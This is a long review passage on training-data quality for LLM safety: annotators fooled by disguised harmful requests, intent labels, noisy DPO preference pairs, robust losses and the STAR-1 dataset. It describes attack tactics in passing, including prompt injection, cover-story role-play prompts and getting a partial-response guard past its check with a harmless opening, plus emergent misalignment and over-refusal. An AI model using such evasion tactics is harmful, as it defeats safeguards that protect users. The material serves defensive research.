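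Ferrao and colleagues tested the labels more directly by training a classifier on the same prompts with each set of labels. Its average F1 score was 0.800 with the original labels and 0.811 with the human ones. Adding the written intents raised it to 0.822. The paper gives a margin of about ±0.012 for its best models' averages, so the improvement from new labels alone could be due to chance.

### Training on the written intent

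Unlike a bare "harmful" label, the intent sentence shows what mattered in a role-play prompt of several hundred words. In the simplest variant, the model is trained by supervised fine-tuning to write the intent and then the label. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, scored 0.750 on two validation sets after this training, compared with 0.668 after training on the label alone. Both versions used the same prompts and labels, so this is the clearest evidence that the intent sentences help.

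The researchers then tried three more elaborate methods. One was direct preference optimization, with the human intent and label as the chosen answer. The rejected answer was the model's own misreading of the prompt, which either led to the wrong label or reached the right label through the wrong intent. Another was distillation, in which a large model wrote out reasoning from the prompt through the human intent to the label, and a smaller model learned to imitate it.

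The last method was reinforcement learning. The model wrote 16 answers to each prompt, and training made the answers with above-average rewards more likely. An answer with the wrong label received no reward. In one version, a correct label in the required format was enough for the full reward. In the other, a judge model also compared the intent described in the answer with the human annotation and reduced the reward if they matched poorly.

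The table gives F1 scores on five test sets. ToxicChat consists of real users' prompts, and XSTest includes many harmless prompts with alarming words.

| Model and training | WildGuard test | XSTest | Aegis 2.0 | ToxicChat | OpenAI Moderation | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, untrained | 0.762 | 0.904 | 0.800 | 0.516 | 0.761 | 0.749 |
| Llama, supervised on intents | 0.856 | 0.908 | 0.803 | 0.664 | 0.728 | 0.792 |
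| Llama, preferences against wrong labels | 0.856 | 0.884 | 0.824 | 0.733 | 0.765 | 0.812 |
| Llama, preferences against wrong intents | 0.851 | 0.909 | 0.814 | 0.708 | 0.766 | 0.809 |
| Llama, reinforcement learning, reward for label | 0.871 | 0.904 | 0.833 | 0.685 | 0.798 | 0.818 |
| Llama, reinforcement learning, reward for label and intent | 0.863 | 0.958 | 0.808 | 0.743 | 0.809 | **0.836** |
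| Gemma-3-12B, supervised on intents | 0.857 | 0.884 | 0.811 | 0.727 | 0.761 | 0.808 |
| Gemma-3-12B, distilled with human intents | 0.876 | 0.936 | 0.805 | 0.702 | 0.792 | 0.822 |
| WildGuard | 0.888 | 0.945 | 0.809 | 0.652 | 0.724 | 0.804 |
| GPT-5.4, untrained for the task | 0.880 | 0.920 | 0.809 | 0.676 | 0.791 | 0.815 |

An 8-billion-parameter model trained on about a thousand prompts outperformed GPT-5.4 and WildGuard, which had 87,000 training examples, a strong result for such a small dataset. But the preference rows show the best of ten training runs, picked by validation score. Across all ten, the version with wrong labels averaged 0.795 and the version with wrong intents averaged 0.786, so neither clearly improved on supervised training at 0.792. The evidence for the intent reward is stronger, although the 95% intervals overlap slightly (0.807 to 0.830 without it, 0.824 to 0.847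 with it).

The intent reward produced large improvements on XSTest and ToxicChat, but it slightly lowered the score on WildGuard's test set, from 0.871 to 0.863, even though that set has by far the most adversarial prompts of the five for which counts are available. On this evidence, the reward did more to stop the model from reacting to alarming words than to help it recognize disguised requests. WildGuard may also have an advantage on its own test set, because its training prompts came from the same process.

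The researchers reviewed the supervised Llama model's individual mistakes and found that disguises still mislead it. The model disagreed with the human label on 61 of the AIMS validation prompts, about a third. In 64% of these cases it called a harmful prompt safe, often after writing an intent that repeated the cover story. One prompt requested a lecture about an invented substance modelled on a known poison, and the model's intent mentioned the substance but not the poison. After preference training, the intent included the poison and the model labelled the prompt harmful.

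On ToxicChat, the supervised model sometimes described the user's intent correctly but still chose the wrong label. When a user asked whether the model was *allowed* to give instructions for illegal activities, the supervised model described the question correctly but labelled it harmful. The reinforcement-learning model wrote almost the same description and labelled it safe. Writing out the intent makes such mistakes easy to spot, but doesn't guarantee that the label will match the intent.

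### Harmful prompts and harmful exchanges

Even a correct label for the user's purpose does not show how a model will respond to the request. In *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation*, Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) gave about 6,000 prompts to seven open models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, producing a dataset of 41,944 prompt-response pairs. Although 53% of the prompts were labelled malicious, only 1,535 pairs (3.7%) contained a harmful response.

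Of the 6,000 prompts, 509 drew a harmful response from at least one of the seven models. Of these, 159 drew a harmful response from just one model, and only 18 did so from all seven. A prompt label is the same whichever model receives the prompt, so it cannot capture these differences between models.

However, the gap between 53% and 3.7% exaggerates the point. Of the 3,178 malicious prompts, 2,658 come from two collections in which "malicious" means prompt injection, an attempt to override a model's instructions. An injection that makes a translation program write a poem counts as malicious under this definition, though the poem harms nobody. The other 520 come from a collection of plainly harmful instructions. The gap also partly reflects the success of the models' safety training, which is supposed to produce safe responses to harmful prompts, so a prompt and its response can have different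 labels without either being wrong.

*CourtGuard* (2026) points out that WildGuard labels prompt harm, response harm and refusal separately, so a system that gives each exchange a single safe-or-unsafe verdict can contradict some of those labels even if every annotator was right.

One language model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, labelled all the responses in Mishra and colleagues' dataset. Two people checked 1,050 pairs. One agreed with the model's labels on 95% of them and the other on 93%, about as often as the two people agreed with each other. The labels are probably accurate enough to show the overall pattern. However, the seven models are small by current standards, and the prompts are single questions rather than parts of a conversation.

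The researchers also trained five guard models on these exchanges and tested them with and without the response. They scored each guard by the area under its precision-recall curve, which is 1 for a perfect classifier and about 0.04 for guessing on this data. Scores ranged from 0.05 to 0.51 with the prompt alone and from 0.65 to 0.89 when the response was included. The guards were trained on prompts together with responses, so a model trained only on prompts might have done better in the prompt-only test.

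A guard can assess a response before it is complete. Given only the first 30% of a response, the five models reached about 85% to 95% of their scores on complete responses. A system could therefore start answering and stop if the text turned harmful, instead of rejecting every suspicious prompt. Mishra and colleagues did not run such a system from start to finish, and they note that an attacker could ask for a harmless opening so that the harmful part comes after the check.

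### What a prompt label can teach

A prompt label can teach a model to recognise what someone is asking for, and works best when the examples differ little in other ways. *OpenSafeIntent* (Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) contains 115 sets of prompts, each with a benign, a malicious and a "dual-use" version of the same task. A dual-use request could serve either purpose. The topic and level of detail stay as constant as possible within each set, so a model can't tell the versions apart by subject alone. The sets are a test, but the same design would suit training data.

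Four annotators accepted the intended purpose of the dual-use prompts 97.8% of the time, and that of the other two kinds of prompt every time. These rates overstate the contrast with AIMS, because the annotators were confirming a proposed answer and a judge model had already screened out sets whose purpose remained unclear after revision.

Labelling a prompt "harmless" or "harmful" cannot teach a model how much help to give when the purpose is uncertain. The training example must show either full help or a refusal, and a small change in wording can decide which. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from OpenAI's o3, which was trained this way. Given two requests for the same hazardous technical details, o3 fully answered the one worded neutrally and refused the one worded slightly more suspiciously.

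OpenAI instead scored the response. A judge gives each answer a score from 0 to 1 for helpfulness and another for safety, and the reward is the product of the two. Instructions for getting into the flatmate's phone might score 1 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, for a reward of 0. A curt refusal might receive 0.1 × 1 = 0.1, while a refusal with useful advice about the quarrel behind the question might receive 0.6 × 1 = 0.6, a difference that a "harmful" label on the prompt could not capture.

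OpenAI compared two otherwise matching models, one given refusal training and the other trained with the new reward. Human reviewers rated 87% of the first model's answers safe and 90% of the second's. They found the second model more helpful in 53% of comparisons and less helpful in 30%. However, OpenAI was testing its own models, and automatic grading showed a small loss of safety on openly malicious requests for help with illegal acts. The new approach also still requires judging purpose, because OpenAI's policy is for the model to refuse when a user states a clear intention to do harm, even if the information would otherwise be allowed.

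An annotator who checks responses only for step-by-step instructions would probably miss some harm. OpenAI's method encourages general, non-operational answers to risky questions, but Uppaal and colleagues found that such answers to dual-use prompts were often unsafe, because they could still reveal a weak point or a useful strategy. Answers that first turned the request into a safer task, and then gave detailed help with it, were unsafe much less often. A language model graded the answers, so the exact rates deserve some caution.

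## What wrong labels do to the trained model

If an annotator believes the story about the jealous tenant and labels the flatmate question harmless, the model is trained on that label like any other. The damage depends on how many labels are wrong and whether the errors are random or concentrated in one kind of request.

### Audits of label errors

In *Unmasking and Improving Data Credibility* (2023), Zhu, Wang and colleagues estimated that an average of 6.16% of the labels were wrong in 11 datasets for training harmless models. Seven of these datasets are different sets of labels for the same collection of online comments, with estimated error rates between 2.2% and 5.7%. The other four contain chatbot conversations, and their rates were mostly higher: 4.5% in PKU-SafeRLHF, 7.0% in BeaverTails, and 12.4% and 15.1% in two sets from the AI company Anthropic. The average for these four is 9.7%,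 which is more relevant to safety fine-tuning than the overall average.

The estimates come from an algorithm that compares each text with the texts most similar to it. The researchers assume that these neighbours share the same correct label, so if their recorded labels differ, at least one must be wrong. If every label has the same chance *e* of being wrong, two neighbours disagree 2*e*(1 − *e*) of the time, so a disagreement rate of 9.5% implies an error rate of 5%. The full method allows different error rates for harmful and harmless texts and compares three neighbours at a time. The software then flags individual labels as likely errors. For example, it flagged the label "unsafe" that annotators had given to a conversation in which a user asked how to hack Amazon for free books and the chatbot replied that there was no legal way to do so.

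People did not check all the flagged labels, and the assumption that neighbours share a label is unreliable for safety data. "How can I read a message without the sender noticing?" is a close neighbour of the flatmate question but has the opposite label, so the algorithm could flag a correct label. It could also miss real errors, because if annotators fall for the same cover story every time, the neighbours will all have the same wrong label.

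In *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024) audited Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset (HH-RLHF), reading the conversations directly. To build the "harmless" part, crowdworkers tried to provoke a chatbot and then picked the more harmful of two responses. The other was recorded as the preferred, or "chosen", response. Anthropic deliberately gave the workers no definition of harm. One worker asked what the chatbot would write if it were eating alphabet soup, while others asked about violent crimes.

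The auditors labelled about 4,200 of the 42,000 chosen conversations. Only 11.8% were acceptable, meaning that the chatbot refused or explained why the request was harmful. Another 44.5% were harmless only because the chatbot failed, for example by repeating the question or producing nonsense. The remaining 43.7% were harmful, far above Zhu and colleagues' figure of 15.1% for Anthropic's harmless data. The two audits don't measure quite the same thing, but a method that looks for labels that differ from their neighbours' would probably miss a fault that runs through the whole dataset.

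### The safer answer may still be harmful

Most of those harmful responses were labeled "chosen" because crowdworkers saw two bad answers and correctly marked the other one as worse. The error comes later, when a developer takes "chosen" to mean "safe".

*Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (Kumar, Smith and Yadav, 2026) measured how often this happens in 43,452 preference pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF and 49,388 from the single-turn part of HH-RLHF, where the user writes only one message. GPT-4o-mini judged every response as safe or unsafe under a policy covering dangerous content, hate speech, sexually explicit material and harassment. The researchers kept a pair only if the chosen response was safe and the rejected one unsafe.

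| | PKU-SafeRLHF | HH-RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs before filtering | 43,452 | 49,388 |
| Chosen response judged unsafe | 82.2% | 6.6% |
| Rejected response judged safe | 2.1% | 87.2% |
| Pairs kept | 6,962 (16.0%) | 3,969 (8.0%) |

In total, 10,931 pairs survived, or 11.8%. (The match with the share of acceptable conversations in the Anthropic audit is a coincidence.)

In most pairs in the PKU-SafeRLHF column, both answers are harmful and the label marks the less harmful one. Sometimes even that choice is doubtful. For example, when a user asks how to hide a licence plate to get free petrol, the rejected response is "Well, is there anything that would actually help?" and the chosen one suggests putting the plate in the boot.

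The 87.2% for HH-RLHF has to be read differently, because the harmless part of that dataset has only about 42,000 conversations. A selection of 49,388 pairs must therefore include some from the "helpful" part, where people asked about things like cooking. Both answers to a question about oregano are safe, so the label isn't wrong, but it records which answer is more useful and not which is safer. Such a label becomes dangerous when the more useful answer is also the harmful one. In one pair, a user asks for a senator's home address, and the chosen response agrees to help while the rejected one refuses.

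Kumar and colleagues used direct preference optimization (DPO) to train three open models on the filtered pairs. Other developers had already removed the models' refusal behaviour. The average share of harmful responses on three test sets fell from 84.9% to 23.5%. It fell to 9.9% when the training went from easy pairs to hard ones, which was the method the paper set out to test. False refusals stayed below 2% on XSTest. The researchers did not train on the unfiltered pairs for comparison, so this experiment does not show how much the filter helped.

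The nearest comparison is a second dataset of 45,175 pairs from BeaverTails. Each pair combined an answer that human annotators had voted safe with one they had voted unsafe. After ordinary DPO on these pairs, Llama-3-8B answered 72.2% of the test prompts harmfully, compared with 22.2% after training on the filtered data. For Qwen3-8B the figures were 58.5% and 38.1%. The BeaverTails set gave worse results despite having four times as many pairs as the filtered data, and Kumar and colleagues suspect label noise. But the BeaverTails pairs also use different prompts, and only 4,617 of them, so noise isn't the only possible explanation.

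### What random flips do to the loss

For each preference pair, DPO computes a margin, *m*:

m = β × [log(π(chosen) / π_ref(chosen)) − log(π(rejected) / π_ref(rejected))]

Here π is the probability that the model gives to an answer, π_ref is the probability that the frozen copy of the model gives to it, and β is a constant, often 0.1. The loss is

L(m) = −log σ(m), where σ(m) = 1 / (1 + exp(−m)).

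A positive margin means that training has raised the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one. Only the difference between the answers counts, so if both explain how to get into the flatmate's phone, the model learns to prefer the milder instructions rather than to refuse.

The size of the loss's slope, 1 − σ(m), determines how strongly a pair with margin m affects the model's update. It is 0.05 for a margin of 3 and 0.95 for a margin of −3. Wrong labels therefore become more influential as training goes on. Once the model has learned to prefer refusals, most correctly labelled pairs have large positive margins and little effect, while a pair with swapped labels has a negative margin and can have 20 times as much effect.

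Now suppose that annotators swap "chosen" and "rejected" at random in a fraction *e* of the pairs. Let *m* be the margin in the correct direction. The expected loss is

(1 − e) × L(m) + e × L(−m),

and its slope is σ(m) − (1 − e). The slope is zero, and the loss smallest, where σ(m) = 1 − e, which gives

m = log((1 − e) / e).

For β = 0.1, the last column of the table converts this margin into how much training raises the ratio of the correct answer's probability to the incorrect answer's.

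| Share of labels flipped | Margin with the smallest loss | Increase in the ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | no limit | no limit |
| 10% | 2.20 | 3.5 billion times |
| 20% | 1.39 | 1 million times |
| 30% | 0.85 | 4,800 times |
| 40% | 0.41 | 58 times |
| 50% | 0 | none |

The factors look enormous because they apply to whole answers. Spread over 100 tokens, 3.5 billion comes to about 25% per token.

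If fewer than 50% of the labels are flipped at random, the margin stays positive, so training still favours the right answer, but more weakly. Whether that is enough depends on how strongly the model preferred the wrong answer before training. Suppose a model starts out 1,000 times as likely to give one particular harmful answer as one particular refusal. With 30% flips, the refusal ends up nearly five times as likely as the harmful answer. With 40% flips, training narrows the gap, but the harmful answer is still 17 times as likely as the refusal.

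The calculation describes an average over many similar pairs. A large model trained for several passes over the same few thousand pairs can also memorise individual wrong labels, and training may stop well before the loss reaches its minimum.

### Losses that allow for noise

In the conservative version of DPO, called cDPO, the developer assumes an error rate ε and uses it to mix the loss for the recorded label with the loss for the reversed one. Deng, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Representation-based Reward Modeling for Efficient Safety Alignment of Large Language Model*, write it as

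(1 − ε) × L(m) + ε × L(−m).

This is the same formula as the expected loss under random flips, but here the developer deliberately applies it to every pair. With ε at 10%, training on a correctly labelled pair stops raising the margin at 2.20. Training on a wrongly labelled pair stops lowering the margin at −2.20 instead of lowering it indefinitely, which limits the harm that memorising the pair can do. However, the model also learns less from all the correctly labelled pairs.

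Robust DPO, or rDPO, tries to cancel the noise. It also needs an assumed error rate, and uses the loss

[(1 − ε) × L(m) − ε × L(−m)] / (1 − 2ε).

If labels really flip at random at the rate ε, the errors cancel on average and leave the loss that correct labels would have given. The two terms have weights of 1.125 and −0.125 when ε is 10%, and 3 and −2 when it is 40%. The larger weights give each label much more influence and make training less stable.

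When the labels are mostly right, the cDPO correction limits the margin, while the rDPO correction keeps increasing it, however large it gets. *CompassDPO* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) trained models on a version of PKU-SafeRLHF with about 27,000 training pairs and no added flips. Llama-3-8B had an attack success rate of 26.6% after DPO, 37.9% after cDPO and 6.6% after rDPO, according to the automatic judge MD-Judge. The order was the same for Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-7B. These results fit the algebra, but rDPO's advantage may come from pushing the margin higher rather than from correcting errors. Pushing it higher could also cause more false refusals, which attack success rate doesn't measure.

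### When errors depend on the request

Both formulas use one error rate for the whole dataset, but annotators make more mistakes on some requests than on others. In the difficult AIMS sample, for example, label changes from safe to harmful were more than twice as common for adversarial prompts as for plain ones.

In a hypothetical dataset, nine in ten pairs concern plain requests, and 2% of their labels are wrong. The rest concern disguised requests, where annotators believe the cover story and mark the harmful answer as chosen 60% of the time. The overall error rate is 7.8%, which looks manageable, and the developer uses it as ε.

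For the disguised requests, the margin with the smallest loss is now negative, at −0.41 with ordinary DPO, −0.34 with cDPO and −0.48 with rDPO. If the model can recognise a disguise by its wording, it learns to refuse the plain question and answer the disguised one. cDPO weakens this error slightly, while rDPO makes it slightly worse because it reinforces whichever answer most annotators preferred. No value of ε below 50% changes the sign. Similarly, if annotators usually mark harmless look-alikes as harmful, the model can learn to refuse them.

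When labels are wrong in a consistent way, adding more data of the same kind doesn't help, because the new examples repeat the same mistaken pattern. A larger dataset does help when the errors are random, because it gives the model more chances to learn the correct pattern.

### Experiments with flipped labels

Liu and colleagues randomly swapped the labels of up to 30% of the training pairs, trained Pythia-2.8B, a small open model, and tested it on prompts from the same dataset. The table gives attack success rates according to MD-Judge. The rate before this training was 73.3%.

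| Training method | No added flips | 10% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 57.1% | 60.8% | 66.3% | 69.1% |
| cDPO | 60.3% | 66.2% | 67.0% | 71.3% |
| rDPO | 57.8% | 59.0% | 60.9% | 65.7% |
| Dr.DPO | 17.0% | 19.9% | 24.6% | 32.0% |
| CompassDPO | 13.0% | 17.0% | 18.9% | 22.1% |

DPO lowered the rate by 16 points without added label flips. Flipping 30% of the labels eliminated about three-quarters of that reduction. The data behind the "no added flips" column still contain any errors the original annotators made.

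CompassDPO, the researchers' own method, does not need an assumed error rate. It starts as ordinary DPO. After the first 30% of training, it finds the pairs in each batch with the most negative margins, where the model's ordering contradicts the label, and mixes in the loss for the reversed label. It limits the average weight of the reversed labels to 30% of the batch. It also reduces the influence of the pairs with the highest losses without removing them. When the researchers tested these two steps separately, reducing the influence of high-loss pairs helped more. Dr.DPO, an earlier method by other researchers, is designed to protect against outliers in the preference data.

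The table is limited evidence that CompassDPO resists noise, because its lead over DPO is almost as large without added flips (44 points) as with 30% flips (47 points). Between those two conditions, CompassDPO's attack success rate rises by 9.0 points and rDPO's by 7.9, although rDPO has less room to get worse. The measured rate also depends on the judge. An NVIDIA classifier put it at 19% instead of 57% for DPO without added flips.

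*Revisiting Robustness for LLM Safety Alignment via Selective Geometry Control* (Yang, Tao and colleagues, 2026), an earlier paper from the same group, proposes a different method called ShaPO. It makes small worst-case changes to the roughly 1% of neurons most closely tied to safety, then trains the model to keep its loss low despite them. This is meant to keep the model's safety from depending on a few finely tuned parameters. One version uses the recorded preference labels, and the other, ShaPO-R, replaces them with a reward model's scores.

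Yang and colleagues flipped up to 40% of the labels and measured the win rate, or how often GPT-4.1-mini preferred the trained model's answer for safety. On Pythia-2.8B without added flips, the win rate was 44.2% for DPO, 56.1% for ShaPO with recorded labels and 57.1% for ShaPO-R. In tests on two small models with 10%, 20% and 40% of labels flipped, DPO's win rate fell markedly, and ShaPO-R had the highest win rate at every flip rate.

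ShaPO-R had an advantage, though, because its reward model had already learned from PKU-SafeRLHF before the researchers flipped any labels. It could therefore supply good judgements while the other methods had to work with the corrupted labels. Another test, on Llama-3-8B with the original labels, suggests how much the reward model matters. The attack success rate was 26.6% with DPO, 18.4% when the researchers added the reward model, and 16.3% with the full method, so about four-fifths of the improvement came from the reward model.

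*CompassDPO* and the ShaPO paper share four authors, and each tests its own method, so they shouldn't count as independent confirmation of each other. Most of the scores for competing methods are identical in both papers. Dr.DPO on Pythia-2.8B is an exception, with an attack success rate of 17.0% in one paper and 30.0% in the other, a gap nearly as large as the effect of flipping 30% of the labels. Both experiments flipped labels at random, which is the easy case for a model trained to refuse disguised requests.

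### Wrong answers in supervised training

A demonstration has no rejected answer, so wrong labels affect training differently. Suppose a fraction *e* of the demonstrations for one kind of harmful request comply and the rest refuse. The loss is smallest when the model also complies with probability *e*. If the model samples its answers from these probabilities, 10% wrong demonstrations lead to about 10% harmful answers. If it always gives the most probable answer, the errors may not show in its answers until they approach half of the demonstrations.

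In *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?*, Ouyang, T and Jin (2025) trained OpenAI's gpt-4o on mixtures of correct and incorrect answers about programming, finance, health and law. Each training set had 6,000 examples, of which 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 90% were correct. For every subject except programming, they ran one series with obvious mistakes and another with subtle ones. A language model graded the answers to 100 questions per subject. The researchers also checked for emergent misalignment, in which training on bad answers in one narrow field makes a model behave harmfully in unrelated conversations.

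One paper warns that performance and safety can deteriorate tenfold or more once over 10% to 25% of the training data is wrong, but it contradicts itself about this range. According to the abstract, 10% to 25% incorrect data greatly reduced performance in the subject of the training data but not moral alignment. The results section calls both effects insignificant, and the discussion reports a roughly tenfold rise in dangerous and misaligned outputs. Without this training, gpt-4o gave one dangerous answer to the 100 programming questions and none in the other subjects, so even a tenfold increase could mean only a few more answers.

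The comparison between 100% and 90% correct data is also unfair, because the "100% correct" point is gpt-4o without any fine-tuning, not gpt-4o trained on 6,000 correct answers. A drop between the two points could come from the incorrect answers or from the fine-tuning itself.

The evidence of harm at much higher error rates is more consistent. Ouyang and colleagues report that models needed at least 50% correct data to recover reliably. They had the models give their most probable answers, which may partly explain the 50% threshold. But in finance, health and law, most of the recovery came between 10% and 25% correct, presumably because gpt-4o could already give many of the right answers. Moral alignment was noticeably affected only when more than 75% of the data was incorrect, and the programming data had no such effect.

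A developer shouldn't treat 10% or 25% as a tolerance for wrong harm labels. The incorrect examples were bad professional advice and faulty code, not harmful requests labelled as harmless, and gpt-4o had already been through safety training. That earlier training could compensate for some bad examples, but a model learning to refuse for the first time doesn't have it. An average error rate also hides errors that cluster in one attack tactic. The most transferable finding is that, when most of the data was wrong, subtle mistakes in finance and law damaged alignment more than obvious ones. A quick check of a dataset is also likely to miss subtle mistakes.

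### Cleaning, relabelling or changing the loss

Cleaning, which removes the pairs that fail a check, is the right remedy when both answers are harmful, because no loss function can teach refusal from a pair that doesn't contain one. PKU-SafeRLHF has a separate safety label for each response, so a developer can find many of these pairs without a new judge. But cleaning can remove most of a dataset. Kumar and colleagues discarded 88% of their pairs, and in the remaining data only 2.1% of the prompts concerned malware and 2.5% fraud. Replacing the chosen answer with a newly written safe one would keep the prompt.

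Filtering also carries the judge's mistakes into the dataset. When two researchers labelled 200 responses from their trained and untrained models, the judge, GPT-4o-mini, agreed with them on 93%. In 13 of the 14 disagreements, it had called a harmful response safe. If it makes the same kind of mistake on the training pairs, some harmful answers remain in the filtered dataset as examples for the model to follow. Other judges would have kept different pairs. Claude Haiku 4.5 agreed with the researchers on 91% of the responses, and Llama Guard 2 on 84.5%.

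Relabelling keeps the examples and can correct errors that depend on the request, provided the new labeller doesn't make the same mistakes. Zhu and colleagues report that classifiers built on BERT, GPT-2 and Llama 2 performed better after Zhu and colleagues' software corrected the labels, but the gain from the human labels in AIMS was small enough to be due to chance.

Collecting several judgements per answer need not be expensive. Zhu and colleagues put the cost of labelling two million online comments, with seven labels per comment and ten judgements per label, at about $2 million, or 1.5 cents per judgement. At that price, three judgements on each of the two answers in Kumar and colleagues' 92,840 pairs would cost about $8,400. Reading long, disguised prompts carefully would cost many times more, but a developer needs to reread only the suspicious ones.

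Deng and colleagues use a softer form of relabelling. They train a small reward model on the language model's internal activity to estimate, for each pair, how likely the chosen answer is to be the safer one. They then use that estimate to set a separate ε for each pair in the cDPO loss. (As written in the paper, ε equals the confidence in the label, which would reverse the good labels. It should presumably be one minus the confidence.) The average rate of unsafe responses fell from 25.7% with DPO to 21.4% for Llama-2-7B, but only to 24.6% for the 13-billion-parameter version. They also replaced the training answers with new ones from the model itself, so the adjusted labels may not explain all of the improvement. And because the small reward model learned from PKU-SafeRLHF, it may miss the same harms the annotators missed.

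Changing the loss takes the least work of the remedies, since nobody has to read the examples, and it suits the scattered mistakes that remain after cleaning and relabelling. But a correct label on an unusual request can look just like a wrong one. Suppose a dataset contains ten examples of a new disguise, all correctly labelled, and the model still ranks the harmful answers above the safe ones. Those pairs have negative margins and high losses, so a method like CompassDPO may partly reverse their labels or reduce their influence. Liu and colleagues found that setting the limit on reversal too high made results worse, and they suggest that reversal then starts to affect pairs that are merely difficult.

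A sensible order is to remove or repair pairs with two harmful answers, have people reread the disguised requests, and only then choose a loss that tolerates some noise. Before training, the developer can also have people reread a random sample for each attack tactic. A sample of 200 per tactic gives an error rate accurate to within about seven percentage points, which is enough to spot a tactic that fools annotators most of the time.

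## Covering the kinds of harm

Accurate labels don't help with requests that the dataset leaves out. To find these gaps, developers list categories of harm and count the examples in each.

### Drawing up the list

Most lists of harms are compiled from existing sources. In *STAR-1*, Wang, Tu and colleagues (2025) describe building a small safety dataset of the same name. They compared published lists with the usage policies of OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic, and merged them into eight categories: hate and harassment, sexual content, violence, self-harm, criminal behaviour, misinformation, privacy, and intellectual property. They gave each category a short definition and a policy with rules for answering. GPT-4o then assigned each prompt to one or more categories, or to "Other" if none fitted.

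Coverage also depends on how a team handles prompts labeled "Other". The Aegis 2.0 team read its "Other" prompts and added nine categories. Wang and colleagues left theirs out of STAR-1 because some were harmless and others were requests that people disagree about, such as those on politically controversial topics that countries handle differently. STAR-1 therefore covers only harms on which there is wide agreement.

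Lists of harms vary widely across the 18 datasets that fed into STAR-1. SimpleSafetyTests has five categories, BeaverTails 14, PKU-SafeRLHF 19 and SALAD-Bench 66. The lists differ partly because some are more detailed, with "romance scams" and "fake invoices" where others have only "fraud", and partly because the datasets have different purposes. SimpleSafetyTests is limited to critical risks such as suicide and scams, while HarmBench also includes copyright violations. HarmfulQA groups its harmful questions under subjects such as history and mathematics, so a developer can't tell from its categories which harms it covers.

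Developers also choose where one category ends and another begins. Wang and colleagues give an example in which someone asks how to write a deceptive email to steal banking details. They classify it under privacy, although their definition of criminal behaviour mentions fraud. Two developers with identical prompts could therefore report very different amounts of fraud. The criminal behaviour category ranges from hacking to human trafficking, so it could seem well covered without any examples about trafficking. More detailed lists of categories reveal such gaps, but they need more examples and leave more room for disagreement about where a prompt belongs.

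### Sharing out the examples

Suppose a developer has collected 100,000 harmful prompts and wants to train on 2,000 of them. The table shows four ways to divide the 2,000, with invented counts. The severity column uses weights of 1 for insults, 2 for fraud and spying, 3 for drugs and 8 for biological weapons. The last column uses results from a pilot test, in which the model gave harmful answers to 2% of the requests about insults, 10% for fraud, 8% for drugs, 20% for spying and 10% for biological weapons.

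| Kind of harm | Prompts collected | By frequency | Equal shares | By severity | By measured weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insults and hate | 52,000 | 1,040 | 400 | 125 | 80 |
| Fraud | 27,000 | 540 | 400 | 250 | 400 |
| Illegal drugs | 14,000 | 280 | 400 | 375 | 320 |
| Spying on people | 6,970 | 139 | 400 | 250 | 800 |
| Biological weapons | 30 | 1 | 400 | 1,000 | 400 |

Dividing the examples by frequency, which is roughly what a random sample does, leaves one about biological weapons. Even training on all 100,000 prompts would give the developer only 30. The rule has some merit, because it puts the effort where most users are, and insults do hurt people. But it gives almost no weight to harms that are rare and catastrophic.

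The other three columns require hundreds of prompts about biological weapons, which someone has to write. Equal shares depend on how the developer divides harms into categories, so splitting fraud into three would raise its share from 400 examples to about 857. Severity weights are a value judgement, although a scale like the three levels in PKU-SafeRLHF at least makes the judgement explicit. Allocating by measured weakness puts more examples where the model fails, but the measurement is least reliable for rare harms. If the pilot test had 20 prompts about biological weapons and the model answered two harmfully, the true rate of harmful answers could plausibly be from about 1% to 32%.

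A workable compromise is to set a minimum number of examples for every category, with a higher minimum for severe harms, and divide the remaining examples according to the model's measured weaknesses. The developer should recount the examples in each category after every cleaning step, because a filter that discards most of a dataset, as Kumar and colleagues' did, can empty a small category.

### STAR-1: from 529,816 prompts to 1,000

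Wang and colleagues started with 529,816 prompts from 18 datasets, but the prompts may be less varied than the number of datasets suggests. WildJailbreak and BeaverTails supplied about 84% of them. The datasets also overlap, since all or part of at least eight comes, directly or through another of the 18, from conversations in which Anthropic's crowdworkers provoked a chatbot.

The team then removed near-copies in three passes. The first looked for shared runs of several words, the second compared vocabulary, and the third compared meaning, using a model that turns each sentence into a list of numbers. The same passes removed prompts that were too close to the test questions. Only 40,961 prompts remained, so more than nine-tenths of the collection repeated other prompts or overlapped with the tests.

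DeepSeek-R1, a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers, received each prompt with the policy for that prompt's category. It produced reasoning that cited the policy, followed by an answer. GPT-4o gave each result three scores from 0 to 10, for safety, use of the relevant rules, and quality of reasoning. The team kept only the 2,368 examples that scored 10 on all three.

The last step evened out the categories and sources. For each example *x*, the team calculated

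P_discard(x) = (share of examples in x's category) × (share of examples from x's source)

and set the value to zero if either share was below average. An example in a category with 30% of the data, from a source with 20%, gets 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06. The team removed the example with the highest value, recalculated, and repeated this until 1,000 remained. Examples from a small category are safe from removal, but the procedure cannot add any. If GPT-4o gave few perfect scores in a category, that category stays small, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that STAR-1 is still uneven.

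They trained five reasoning models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. The share of safe responses on four test sets, averaged over the five models, rose by 40 percentage points, to between 90% and 96%. For comparison with a larger dataset, they used SafeChain, which has 40,000 examples with reasoning.

| Training data | 1.5B model, safe responses | 7B model, safe responses |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.8% | 45.4% |
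| SafeChain, random 1,000 | 66.1% | 67.1% |
| SafeChain, all 40,000 | 71.3% | 70.6% |
| STAR-1 pipeline, 1,000 with lower scores | 76.0% | 83.9% |
| STAR-1, 1,000 with top scores | 90.3% | 93.3% |

Using forty times as much SafeChain data added only about four or five points, while using better-scoring examples added roughly 9 to 14. Removing the written reasoning from STAR-1 also lowered the 7B model's score by 14 points. These results are good reasons to care about how the answers are written. They are weaker evidence for diversity, which Wang and colleagues list as a design principle but do not test separately. Testing it would require comparing their balanced 1,000 examples with a random 1,000 from the same 2,368, with results for each category.

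### Less Is Safer: selecting by features inside a model

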